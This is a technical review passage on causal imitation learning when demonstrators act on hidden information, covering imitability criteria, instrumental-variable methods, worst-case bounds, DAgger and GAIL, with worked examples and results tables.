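P(y | do(π)) = Σ_{x,z} P(z) π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

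Setting π(x | z) equal to P(x | z) makes the two lines identical. The last factor is unknown if nobody recorded the reward, but the imitator doesn't need to compute it because it is the same in both lines.

To prove that the criterion is also necessary, Zhang and colleagues construct a model in which the imitator must fail. Take a graph with two latent coins, U₁ and U₂. U₁ affects the action X and a visible variable V, while U₂ affects V and the outcome Y. X and V also affect Y. The imitator cannot choose its inputs well here. Leaving V out leaves the path X ← U₁ → V → Y open, and including V opens the path X ← U₁ → V ← U₂ → Y, on which V is a collider. Now let

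X = U₁, V = U₁ ⊕ U₂, Y = X ⊕ V ⊕ U₂

Each coin enters Y twice and cancels, so the demonstrator always gets Y = 0, which counts as success. An imitator that replaces X with a rule based on V removes one copy of U₁. Since V on its own reveals nothing about U₂, the imitator gets Y = 0 only half the time. The full proof builds the same kind of model for any graph that fails the test, with every coin reaching the outcome by exactly two routes until the imitator replaces the demonstrator.

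A failed test therefore means the imitator fails in at least one model that fits the graph, though it may still succeed in the true model.

### Where the graph comes from

The test requires a causal graph, which the records do not contain. The first two versions in the table differ only in the arrow from the tail light to the reward. Whether copying works depends on that arrow, but no amount of footage can show whether it exists, because neither variable appears in the footage.

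Kumor and colleagues acknowledge this as a main limitation of their approach. They call it a "fundamental requirement" because any agent that operates among latent variables must somehow encode knowledge that its observations do not supply. They are right that some assumption is unavoidable, since the same records fit different effects. But this does not make any particular graph more credible, and the guarantee is only as credible as the graph it assumes.

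A graph requires less knowledge than a full model. It shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly or in what way, and engineers can debate each arrow separately. To be cautious, they can include any arrow they are unsure about, provided that the inputs still come before the action. Extra arrows can only add paths, so a policy that passes the test with them would also pass without them. But if the graph has too many doubtful arrows, the policy will never pass. Other methods replace the graph with instruments or bounds, which require their own assumptions.

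### Matching the demonstrator and knowing the result

An imitator that passes the test may have no idea how well it is doing. In the chain without common causes, the action X affects an intermediate step W, which affects the outcome Y. Taking each action as often as the demonstrator did gives

P(y | do(π)) = Σ_{x,w} P(y | w) P(w | x) P(x) = P(y)

The equation holds even if nobody recorded Y, although P(y | w) is then unknown.

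In the reverse case, the records include Y, but a latent variable U influences both X and Y. The front-door formula then identifies the effect of every action:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

The formula first estimates the action's effect on W, which U does not confound, and then W's effect on the outcome, adjusting for the demonstrator's action. But the path X ← U → Y stays open, so the demonstrator's performance is not imitable. In the model where the demonstrator always succeeds and every imitator succeeds half the time, the demonstrator sets X equal to U, W takes the value of X, and the outcome is a success when W equals U.

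In other models with the same graph, the recorded probabilities are enough to find a policy that works. Zhang and colleagues call the demonstrator's performance practically imitable when some policy matches it in every model that fits both the graph and the records. In their example, U is 1 in 90 per cent of cases, and the demonstrator chooses the opposite of U 90 per cent of the time. W matches the action 90 per cent of the time, and the agent succeeds when W differs from U. The demonstrator succeeds 82 per cent of the time, while a clone that reproduces the frequency of each action succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. The front-door formula gives a success rate of 82 per cent for always choosing action 0, so an imitator that does this matches the demonstrator.

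If the records omit the reward, a recorded variable S can sometimes stand in for it. S must carry all of the action's influence on the reward, as sales might for a company's profit. The imitator then needs to match only the distribution of S. With two actions and two values of S, the required probability of action 1 is

q = (P(s) − P(s | do(0))) / (P(s | do(1)) − P(s | do(0)))

This works if the effects on S are identifiable and q lies between 0 and 1. In an experiment where the intermediate step was a picture of a handwritten digit, the reward distribution of an imitator trained this way differed from the demonstrator's by 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for a clone. Any policy returned by the search procedure that finds such stand-ins is correct, but the procedure may fail to find one that exists.

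### Several decisions in a row

When an agent acts repeatedly, a later action can repair an earlier mistake. For example, a driver hears on the radio which of two motorway exits is open, moves into the lane on that side, and later takes the exit nearest to that lane. A sign just before the exits also shows which one is open. An imitator without a radio has to guess the lane. If it then clones the driver's choice of exit given the lane, it follows its own guess and takes the open exit half the time, but if it clones the choice given the sign, it always takes the open exit. This example matches one of the graphs that Kumor and colleagues analyse, in which the first action is impossible to imitate by itself but the pair of actions is imitable.

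The sequential π-backdoor criterion checks actions from last to first. It treats the last action as if it were the only one, then replaces it in the graph with the imitator's version, whose only incoming arrows come from its chosen inputs. It then checks the previous action in the altered graph, and so on. An action passes if its inputs block the back-door paths, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the imitator makes the later decisions. The choice of lane passes for the second reason, provided the exit depends on the sign. If the sign came after the exits, the imitator could not match the driver.

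An older extension of the back-door criterion to sequences guarantees that the effects of actions are identifiable, but this is not enough for imitation. Suppose the demonstrator's first action copies a hidden coin flip U₁. The demonstrator then sees V = U₁ ⊕ U₂ and copies it with the second action. The outcome is a success when the XOR of the two actions and U₂ is 0, so the demonstrator always succeeds. This case satisfies the older criterion, yet the imitator succeeds only half the time because its first action carries no information about U₁.

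Kumor and colleagues prove that their criterion is both sufficient and necessary. They also give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs whenever they exist, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. To measure what the wrong inputs cost, they drew 10,000 random models for each of four graphs and compared the average rewards of demonstrators and clones:

| Graph | Inputs chosen by the criterion | Recorded direct causes only | Everything visible |
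|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 3, where a later action repairs an earlier one | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 4 | Not imitable | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Sampling error alone would produce gaps of about 0.05 per cent. Both common habits, using everything visible and using whatever the demonstrator used, failed on some graphs, but the failures were small, even on the graph that is not imitable. The losses of one half in the worked examples come from models designed to do as much damage as possible, and a randomly chosen model rarely does that much.

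### Influences that operate only sometimes

An ordinary graph includes an arrow even if the influence is active only in some circumstances. Jamshidi and colleagues add labels that switch an arrow off in the circumstances where the influence is inactive. In their example, a driver adjusts to a speed limit that the records omit. The limit also affects how good the driving is, so the test fails. In heavy traffic, however, the driver's speed does not depend on the limit, so the arrow from the limit to the action disappears and cloning works.

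To match the demonstrator overall, the imitator must pass the test in every context, though it may use different inputs in each. Suppose the limit does not influence the driver in heavy traffic and does not affect the outcome on an empty road. The ordinary graph contains both arrows and fails the test, but each context's own graph lacks one of them and passes. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that passing in every context is also sufficient if the variables that define the contexts have no causes outside that group. The ordinary test requires one check, but the number of contexts to check can grow exponentially. The general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist.

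Labels can also make effects identifiable. Suppose a company sets its prices according to hidden demand, except in a recession, when it ignores demand. Records from recessions then reveal the unconfounded effect of price on sales, and the imitator can use this to match the company's distribution of sales at all times. The calculation makes the strong assumption that a recession changes sales only by changing the price. In a simulation of a more general version, the demonstrator earned an average of 1.367, the imitator that used the labels earned 1.358, and two simple clones earned 1.194 and 1.193.

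### Doing better than the demonstrator

Cloning aims only to equal the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then for a policy that earns a high reward. Bareinboim and colleagues set out a version that allows for latent confounders, an approach that Kangrui Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. The records must include the features Y on which the reward depends, but the reward function R can be any member of a known family. The imitator solves

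min_π max_R ( E[R(Y)] − E_π[R(Y)] )

The inner step finds the reward function that gives the demonstrator the greatest advantage over the imitator, and the outer step finds the imitator policy that minimizes this advantage. If the minimized advantage is negative, the imitator beats the demonstrator under every reward function in the family.

Suppose a driver keeps the right distance, Y = 1, only 90 per cent of the time because of operating errors. Action 1 always produces Y = 1, and the reward is αY for some unknown positive α. A clone reproduces the errors and earns 0.9α on average. An imitator that solves the problem above always takes action 1 and earns α. The improvement comes entirely from knowing that α is positive, since with a negative α the same policy would do worse than the driver.

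A latent confounder misleads this method too. If the driver reacts to a hidden braking signal and always ends up with Y = 1, the records show Y = 1 after both actions. An imitator that treats these figures as the effects of the actions concludes that any policy will produce Y = 1. If the right action depends on the signal, the imitator earns only 0.5α.

The remedy is to consider only policies whose inputs satisfy the sequential criterion and include nothing unnecessary. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the effects of all such policies are identifiable. Cloning can still be correct with an unnecessary input, but that input can make it impossible to compute what other policies would achieve, so the imitator has to remove it before searching for improvements. In a simulation of a two-decision problem, causal cloning matched the demonstrator. Causal inverse reinforcement learning did better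 than the demonstrator, but it also received a hint about how the reward depended on two of its five features. The ordinary versions of both methods did worse.

### Long tasks

The sequential criterion is slow to apply to a robot that acts a thousand times or more, and the lists of inputs it produces keep getting longer. Tagor and colleagues needed about four hours to compute the lists for 2,000 steps. They reduced this to seconds by solving the problem for a few steps and reusing that solution, shifted in time, across the whole task. They prove that the shortcut is correct if influences, including latent ones, reach back only a fixed number of steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

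They then gave the selected inputs to four learning methods: cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the imitator to produce behaviour that this network misclassifies. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's recorded steps and 0 for the imitator's own, then learns from those rewards. IQ-Learn estimates the value of each action so that the implied rewards explain the demonstrations. The tasks were the windy mazes for the four-legged robot and similar mazes for a humanoid robot, whose vibration sensor picked up hidden tremors. The table shows success rates in per cent after the pattern of disturbance changed.

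| | Four-legged, medium maze | Four-legged, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Cloning, selected inputs | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| GAIL, selected inputs | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL, selected inputs | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| IQ-Learn, selected inputs | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Cloning, all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
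| Best of the other three, all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The demonstrators' own rates are low because they could not foresee the wind or the tremors either. In the large humanoid maze, the rates are too low and too uncertain to rank the methods. In the other mazes, SQIL and IQ-Learn with the selected inputs did much better than cloning as the tasks grew longer. But both methods also practised for two million steps in the simulated mazes, so their advantage does not come from the recordings alone.

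Selecting inputs helps more when the hidden disturbance corrupts the unwanted sensor more. In the medium maze, when the compass had 15 per cent of its usual disturbance, ordinary GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn all succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, close to the rate for the versions with selected inputs. At 50 per cent of the usual disturbance, ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn never succeeded and ordinary GAIL succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while every version with selected inputs still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

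Tagor and colleagues also prove that some common ways of making imitators robust cannot substitute for choosing the right inputs. Those methods change how much weight each recorded situation receives, but the imitator still learns what the demonstrator did given everything visible. In a one-step example with an exposed route and a sheltered one, a clone that uses the compass scores 0.72 in the original wind and 0.52 when the wind picks up. A clone that ignores the compass scores 0.75 and 0.58, the same as the demonstrator.

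In the mazes, the imitator cannot see the robot's orientation, so the condition for guaranteed imitation is not met. The criterion can only guide the choice of which sensors to ignore there, and the success rates are the evidence that this guidance is useful.

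## Recovering the hidden information from the records

If an imitator fails the graph-based test, no selection of its recorded inputs guarantees that it will match the demonstrator. It may still succeed if engineers can assume more than the graph shows, such as that a hidden disturbance soon dies out, a hidden fact never changes, or the confounding is weak.

### Earlier history as an instrument

During holidays, airline prices and ticket sales rise together because demand drives both, so a learner could conclude from the records that higher prices attract customers. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* points out that data on fuel prices can correct this mistake. Fuel prices affect what an airline charges but not how many people want to fly, so any link between fuel prices and sales must come from the ticket price. A variable like this is called an instrument.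 It must be independent of the confounder (here demand), help predict the input being studied, and affect the outcome only through that input.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses a demonstrator's earlier states as instrumental variables. Its main example is a pilot flying a quadcopter in unrecorded wind. The pilot has no private knowledge of the wind, so the aim is to recover what the pilot intended to do in each position.

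A small linear version shows the problem. Let s_t be the distance to the right of a straight course and a_t the recorded sideways movement, so that s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t. The pilot always tries to remove half of the distance, but each gust u pushes the craft during two consecutive movements:

a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}

The gusts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A gust that has just pushed the craft to the right is still pushing it to the right during the next movement, so the pilot's corrections look weaker in the records than they were. A clone fits the slope

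E[s_t a_t] / E[s_t²] = −1 / 4 = −0.25

and therefore corrects half as strongly as the pilot intended. When the clone flies in the same wind, its mean squared distance from the course is 8, compared with 4 for the pilot. More recordings would only confirm the slope of −0.25.

The previous position, s_{t−1}, came before both of the gusts that affect a_t. Using it as the instrument gives

E[s_{t−1} a_t] / E[s_{t−1} s_t] = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5

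which is the pilot's true rule.

Swamy and colleagues extend this calculation to neural networks with two methods. DoubIL trains an ordinary clone and runs it in a simulator for one step from each recorded state. The simulated next state contains fresh noise, so a second policy can safely learn to predict the recorded next action from it. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains one network to use the previous state to predict the difference between the recorded action and the imitator's, and it adjusts the imitator until the previous state no longer helps predict that difference.

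If the noise has the same distribution when the imitator acts, the guarantee is

J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ c κ ε T²

J is the expected total reward over T steps, with each reward between −1 and 1, and ε is the error that remains after training. The constant c depends on the noise and is 1/2 for a standard normal distribution. κ is 1 for a perfect instrument and grows as the instrument gets weaker. Even with κ = 1, ε must be below 0.04 in a task of 100 steps for the bound to rule out any possible result. In tests on two simulated robots, both methods did better than the bound suggests, clearly outperforming cloning and nearly matching the demonstrator when they had enough data.

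The method assumes that the noise is added to the action, so it does not need inputs that pass the graph-based test. Without that assumption, an instrument provides only upper and lower bounds.

Swamy and colleagues also propose comparing the two fitted policies to detect confounding. In the example, the slopes differ by 0.25, which is the average push from the wind per unit of distance. The comparison is consistent with the earlier result that one cannot detect a confounder from the records alone, because it also assumes that the instrument is valid. If the pilot also reacted to the previous position, the slopes could differ even without wind.

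### Noise that lasts longer than expected

If each gust lasted for three movements instead of two, the position one step back would be affected by a gust that is still blowing, so it would no longer be a valid instrument.

| Each gust affects | Slope of ordinary clone | Instrument one step back | Instrument two steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two movements | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Three movements | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.50 |

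Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, ran this kind of experiment and found that both of the 2022 methods performed substantially worse. They propose a test for choosing the instrument. For each candidate state, they fit a policy whose errors average zero at every value of the candidate, then check whether the errors are fully independent of the candidate. Under their model's assumptions, only a valid instrument passes.

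The test cannot work if all the relationships are linear and all the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve). In the example, fitting the slope of −0.34 makes the errors uncorrelated with the position one step back. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the invalid instrument passes the test too.

To be safe, an engineer could use a position from further back as the instrument, but it would be a weaker one. If gusts last for two movements, the correlation between the current position and an earlier one is 0.75 one step back and halves with each additional step. Each halving roughly quadruples the number of records needed for the same precision.

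### Hidden knowledge and hidden noise together

Records often omit both things the demonstrator knew and noise that nobody saw. An airline's pricing staff know about coming events that raise demand, but not about fluctuations in operating costs that will also alter the final price. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, handle the two separately. They write the recorded action as

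a_t = π_E(s_t, w_t) + n_t

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, w_t is what only the demonstrator knows and n_t is the noise. They assume that noise from k or more steps ago is independent of the current noise. The imitator should use its history h_t to infer what it can about w_t, but a clone that does this also learns to reproduce the noise. The history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, can serve as an instrument, so the imitator looks for a policy that satisfies

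E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Their algorithm, DML-IL, trains a model to continue a recording from h_{t−k} for k steps, then trains the policy on these generated continuations. The difference in total reward between the demonstrator and the imitator is at most

T² (c ε ν + 2δ)

Here ν measures how weak the instrument is, and it never falls as k grows. δ is an upper limit on how much of the demonstrator's knowledge cannot be determined from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ.

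Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed, which only the demonstrator knew. The imitators learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps each, and DML-IL earned the highest rewards among them. In the pricing task, clones did little better than random with or without the history, so the history did not help until the noise was removed. ResiduIL removed the noise but could not infer demand. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did only about as well as ResiduIL, because demand changed roughly every 30 steps and the older history contained little information about current demand.

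In general, nobody can verify k from the records, and Shao and colleagues warn that noise in healthcare often isn't simply added to the action. The method also targets a form of the conditional policy, so it still allows self-delusion unless the recorded states reveal what the demonstrator knew.

### Very long recordings

Vuorio and colleagues address self-delusion directly. They prove that endless records can identify the interventional policy if the hidden fact θ stays fixed during each recording and every combination of situation and action recurs. An endless recording then shows everything about how the environment and the demonstrator behave under one value of θ, so the recording can stand in for θ.

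For each recording i, the imitator counts how often each action led to each next situation, which gives p̂_i(s′ | s, a), and how often the demonstrator chose each action, which gives π̂_i(a | s). When the imitator acts, it compares its own history with every recording and gives recording i a weight proportional to

Π_t p̂_i(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

It then chooses each action with probability equal to the weighted average of the π̂_i(a | s). The weights leave out how likely the demonstrator was to take each action, because the interventional policy requires this. With infinitely many such recordings, the procedure yields exactly that policy.

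In the five-armed bandit, for example, after a failed pull of arm 3, the recordings in which arm 3 is best have about 8 per cent of the total weight. This matches the correct probability calculated earlier, and the imitator finds it without anyone labelling the recordings.

The method works here because the demonstrator sometimes pulls the wrong arms. If it always pulled the best one, no recording would show how often the others pay out. Even with this demonstrator, a recording of 100 pulls includes only about ten pulls of each wrong arm, so an estimate of a 0.25 payout rate would typically be off by about 0.14. The imitator would also have to consult every recording before each action.

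In the practical version, the imitator explores the real environment instead of needing endless recordings. A neural network learns to summarise the hidden fact θ in whatever form best predicts what happens next. Because the imitator does not know θ, its actions carry no information about it, and the network has to rely on their results. The network then summarises each of the demonstrator's recordings, and a policy learns to clone the demonstrator given the situation and the summary. When the imitator acts, it updates the summary as it observes the results. This method requires no rewards and no further help from the demonstrator.

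In the bandit, the trained network closely matched the interventional policy. Vuorio and colleagues also tried three control tasks. One was a simulated moon landing in which the controls for the left and right engines might be swapped, and only the demonstrator knew whether they were. In the other two, a robot had to run at a hidden speed or to a hidden place, and the imitator got only noisy hints. Ordinary clones did much worse than clones that received the hidden information. In two tasks, the new method matched DAgger, which can query the demonstrator for the right action, and it came close in the third. GAIL beat the ordinary clone only in the moon landing.

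These experiments used unlimited demonstrations, and the researchers did not try to reduce the amount of data the method needs. The method does not correct drift in situations the demonstrations never covered. The assumption that θ is fixed also fails for a car that drives from a dry road onto an icy one.

### Choosing for the worst case

When no assumption identifies the right policy, an agent can choose the policy with the best guaranteed result across all models that fit the records. In the earlier example with two actions, the natural bounds guarantee a success rate of at least 0.4 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 0. The agent would therefore choose action 1, although no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's success rate of 0.6.

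Ruan, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with many steps in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2024). If hidden variables confound both the rewards and the transitions between situations, there is a model that fits the records in which every imitator does worse than the demonstrator from every starting situation.

If the confounding affects only the rewards or only the movement, the imitator may be able to do better. It searches for the policy that minimises the largest possible shortfall in its total reward compared with the demonstrator's. If this shortfall is zero or negative, the imitator will do at least as well as the demonstrator. With confounded rewards and a single decision, this guarantee is impossible for the same reason as in the two-action example, so the imitator needs later decisions that let it reach better situations. In simulated driving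 where only the demonstrator knew that the road was slippery, this method earned more reward than cloning or GAIL. The assumption that either the rewards or the movement is free of confounding remains untested, and ice, for example, would affect both how the car moves and how safe the driving is.

Offline reinforcement learning learns from fixed records that include rewards. Sometimes these records also include a step between the action and its result that lets the learner estimate the action's effect instead of only bounding it. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the action is a doctor's prescription and the step is the amount of the drug the patient actually takes. Its method uses the recorded amount to reweight the records, much like the front-door formula, so that standard learning methods estimate the effect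 of prescribing. This fails if the hidden variable also affects the amount, as when sicker patients skip more doses.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a guaranteed minimum for the long-run reward of each action:

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × (r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]) + (1 − P(a | s)) × (r_min + γ min V)

V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) of any action in situation s, and γ discounts later rewards. For the share of cases where the demonstrator took action a, the formula uses the recorded reward r and next situation s′. For the rest, it uses the lowest possible reward, r_min, and the worst possible next situation.

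The video game Pong shows why such caution is needed. The demonstrator sees the whole screen, but the learner cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so the records make central shots look better than they are. Standard deep Q-learning never learned to play well from these records. Across twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden, the cautious version of deep Q-learning consistently did better than the standard one.

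An agent that chooses the action with the highest guaranteed success rate can still choose wrongly. The formula favours actions that the demonstrator took often, because fewer cases have to be assigned the worst outcome. In the two-action example, the agent would choose action 1, which is guaranteed to succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. In the hidden-difficulty model, action 1 succeeds exactly 40 per cent of the time, while action 0 would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

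### Limits on the strength of confounding

Assuming weak confounding gives less pessimistic answers. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far hidden variables can shift the odds that the demonstrator takes an action. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the limit Λ is 2, knowing the hidden variables could at most double or halve the odds calculated from the recorded information alone. A Λ of 1 means no confounding.

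In the two-action example, the demonstrator takes each action half the time, so a Λ of 2 keeps the probability of action 1 between 1/3 and 2/3 in every kind of case. The success rates then have these ranges:

| Λ | Action 1 | Action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 to 0.87 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.70 |

Action 1 is certain to be better for any Λ below 3. But in the hidden-difficulty model, the demonstrator always takes action 1 in easy cases and never in hard ones, so no finite Λ is large enough to allow for this behavior. Whoever chooses Λ has to rely on prior beliefs about the demonstrator, as with other limits of this kind. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data that resolves the confounding when the range of possible results is wide.

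Long tasks need much stricter limits on confounding. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports applications to sepsis treatment and to a trial with autistic children. The analysis could still rank policies with a limit above 5 when confounding affected only one decision, but the results became uninformative at a limit of about 1.5 when it affected every decision. A factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions can compound to about 58.

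*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) instead limits how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of each next situation, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. The limit can differ between situations, so an engineer can allow for more confounding where it seems more likely.

### Hidden facts that become more or less common

Sometimes the records omit a fact that the imitator can see when it acts. A hospital might remove patients' details from its records for privacy but show them to a robot carer. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) shows that the imitator can still be unable to tell the best policy from the worst.

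In a simple version of their example, one type of patient needs help from the left and the other from the right. The demonstrator always chooses correctly, and 70 per cent of the recordings show help from the left, but the recordings don't show the patient's type. If the imitator knows that it will meet the same mix of patients, and 70 per cent of them are type 1, it can infer that type 1 needs help from the left. But if the mix may have changed, type 1 could have made up either 70 or 30 per cent of the recorded patients, and in the second case type 1 needs help from the right. An imitator that guesses wrong will fail with every patient. If the recorded patients are split equally, the imitator cannot tell which side each type needs, even when the mix stays the same.

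The difficulty depends on what the hidden fact influences. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if it affects the rewards but not how situations develop, the records can fit both an optimal and a disastrous policy. If it does not affect the rewards, a policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of situations and actions earns the same average reward as the demonstrator. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid whose walls were missing from the records but visible when it acted. It did about equally well whether or not the frequencies of the wall arrangements had changed since the records were made.

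In a simulated recommendation service, imitators learned from 100 demonstrations by an optimal policy. They achieved the best possible score when the mix of users was the same as in the demonstrations, and their score fell as the mix changed. When the distribution of users' characteristics was the mirror image of the recorded one, the imitators learned disastrous policies, although they still did well on their training objective.

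Assuming a limit on how much the mix can have changed narrows the set of policies the imitator has to consider, but nobody can check that limit from the records. If the imitator receives rewards as it acts, it can correct for the change instead. Tennenholtz and colleagues give more weight to the records that best match the imitator's own experience, and prove that the imitator approaches an optimal policy. In most of their four simulated care tasks, which included feeding and dressing, this correction improved results when the mix of patients had changed. They do not prove that the records make learning faster than rewards alone would.

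## Asking the demonstrator, experimenting and acting

Methods that rely only on records need assumptions about the hidden information, and engineers usually cannot check those assumptions against the records. An imitator that can question the demonstrator, or try actions and observe the results, can make fewer assumptions.

### Asking what the demonstrator would do

The best-known method that questions the demonstrator is DAgger. Engineers train an ordinary clone on recordings and let it act. The demonstrator then says what it would have done in each situation the clone reached. The engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the clone and repeat the process. If a clone of a human driver strays onto the verge, the next round of training includes the driver's advice on how to get back onto the road.

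Ortega and colleagues designed a similar procedure, which they call counterfactual teaching, to prevent self-delusion. A training episode has four steps:

1. Engineers draw a hidden fact θ at random and show it to the demonstrator but not to the agent.
2. The agent assigns a probability to each action the demonstrator might take, then samples its own action from those probabilities.
3. The demonstrator names the action it would take. The agent's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that action.
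4. The environment responds to the agent's own action. The agent adds the action and the response to its history, but not the demonstrator's answer, and returns to step 2.

The penalty depends only on how much probability the agent gave to the action the demonstrator would have taken, not on whether the agent's own action was good.

Suppose the agent is learning the five-armed bandit, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It chose arm 3 without knowing which arm was best, so arm 3 is best in only about 8 per cent of the training games that begin this way. The demonstrator will name arm 3 as the next pull in 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 14 per cent of those games, which matches the probability of arm 3 under the interventional policy. By contrast, in recordings where the demonstrator first pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, it pulls arm 3 again 27 per cent of the time.

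Ortega and colleagues prove the general result. The agent's past actions depended only on its own history, so they add no information about θ to what the observations provide. The predictions with the lowest average penalty are therefore

P(a_t | do(a_1, …, a_{t−1}), o_1, …, o_{t−1})

The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent these predictions.

An imitator that predicts 27 per cent predicts the recorded demonstrator perfectly, but it errs by applying this prediction to a game in which it pulled the first arm itself. DAgger was originally designed to correct drift, and Ortega and colleagues note that its advantage over cloning shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the demonstrator. But when the demonstrator knows something the imitator can't see, a more flexible network or more recordings won't remove the bias, so the imitator still needs the demonstrator's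 answers.

The two procedures differ more in purpose than in practice. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes counterfactual teaching as equivalent to an interactive method that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. DAgger makes nearly the same correction if the imitator receives its whole history as input, but the original recordings stay in the training data and pull the predictions slightly towards the conditional policy. With 25 recordings and 180 of the imitator's own games, the predicted chance of pulling arm 3 again would be 15 per cent instead of 14.

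A fully informed demonstrator's answers don't teach an agent to look for information. In the Corners task, DAgger helped only a little, because a demonstrator that knows the right corner always recommends the direct route and never a search. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that questioning such a demonstrator leads to QMDP, a policy that chooses as if all uncertainty were about to disappear and so never acts just to find something out.

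### Practising without asking

Learning is on-policy if it uses situations that the learner's own actions produced, as DAgger does, and off-policy if it uses situations that someone else's actions produced, as behavioural cloning does. GAIL, which trains a second network to tell the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's, is also on-policy, but needs only recordings of the demonstrator and a chance to practise.

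Swamy and colleagues study tasks with a hidden context that stays fixed throughout an episode. The imitator is bound to make mistakes at first, so they ask whether it eventually does as well as the demonstrator. They measure the average imitation gap,

(J(demonstrator) − J(imitator)) / T

where J is the expected total reward over T steps. If the gap tends to zero as T grows, the early mistakes no longer matter. The limits they prove on the long-run gap depend on what the training compares:

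| Method | What training compares | Limit on the long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The imitator's actions and the demonstrator's answers, on the imitator's own histories | H × the mismatch that remains late in the episode |
| GAIL | The imitator's behaviour and the recorded behaviour | The mismatch that remains late in the episode |
| Behavioural cloning | The imitator's predictions and the recorded actions, on the demonstrator's histories | The sum of the mismatches at every step |

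H is the largest loss a single mistake can cause if the demonstrator then takes over and recovers from it. For DAgger and GAIL, the gap disappears if the mismatch is eliminated. The guarantee for cloning is weaker because errors from the first few steps count in full, no matter how long the episode lasts.

A walk along a cliff shows that cloning can perform this badly. Suppose the imitator has probability 1/(t + 1) of falling at step t and earns nothing after a fall. Its error at each step tends to zero, but its chance of surviving T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), so its average reward also tends to zero. The example has no hidden context, so the loss comes entirely from early errors. Because nobody can recover from the fall, H grows with the length of the task, and the guarantee for DAgger gives no useful bound.

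The guarantees for hidden contexts require that the history eventually contain enough information about the context to make the comparisons in the table, and that some policy available to the imitator eliminate the mismatch. The simplified motorway example fails the first condition because the unseen influence takes a new value each time and leaves no evidence that the imitator could use in a later decision.

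In the bandit, practice can correct the imitator's self-delusion without asking the demonstrator anything. A wrong arm pays out only 25 per cent of the time. An imitator convinced that a wrong arm is best still pulls the best arm in 10 per cent of rounds, so it wins 30 per cent of the time, while the demonstrator wins 55 per cent of the time in the recordings. GAIL's second network can detect this difference without knowing which arm is best, and training then discourages the imitator from getting stuck on a wrong arm.

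Engineers had noticed the same failure in self-driving cars, which tended to repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. To find out when it happens, they simulated five-armed bandits for 2,000 rounds, varying how often the demonstrator chose a wrong arm and how often the feedback was misleading, and ran 100 trials for each combination. An agent that used the interventional posterior matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information. An agent that used the conditional posterior matched it for some combinations, but for others it kept pulling the arm it had tried first, which was the right one in only a fifth of the trials. A slight change in either error rate could be enough to make this agent latch.

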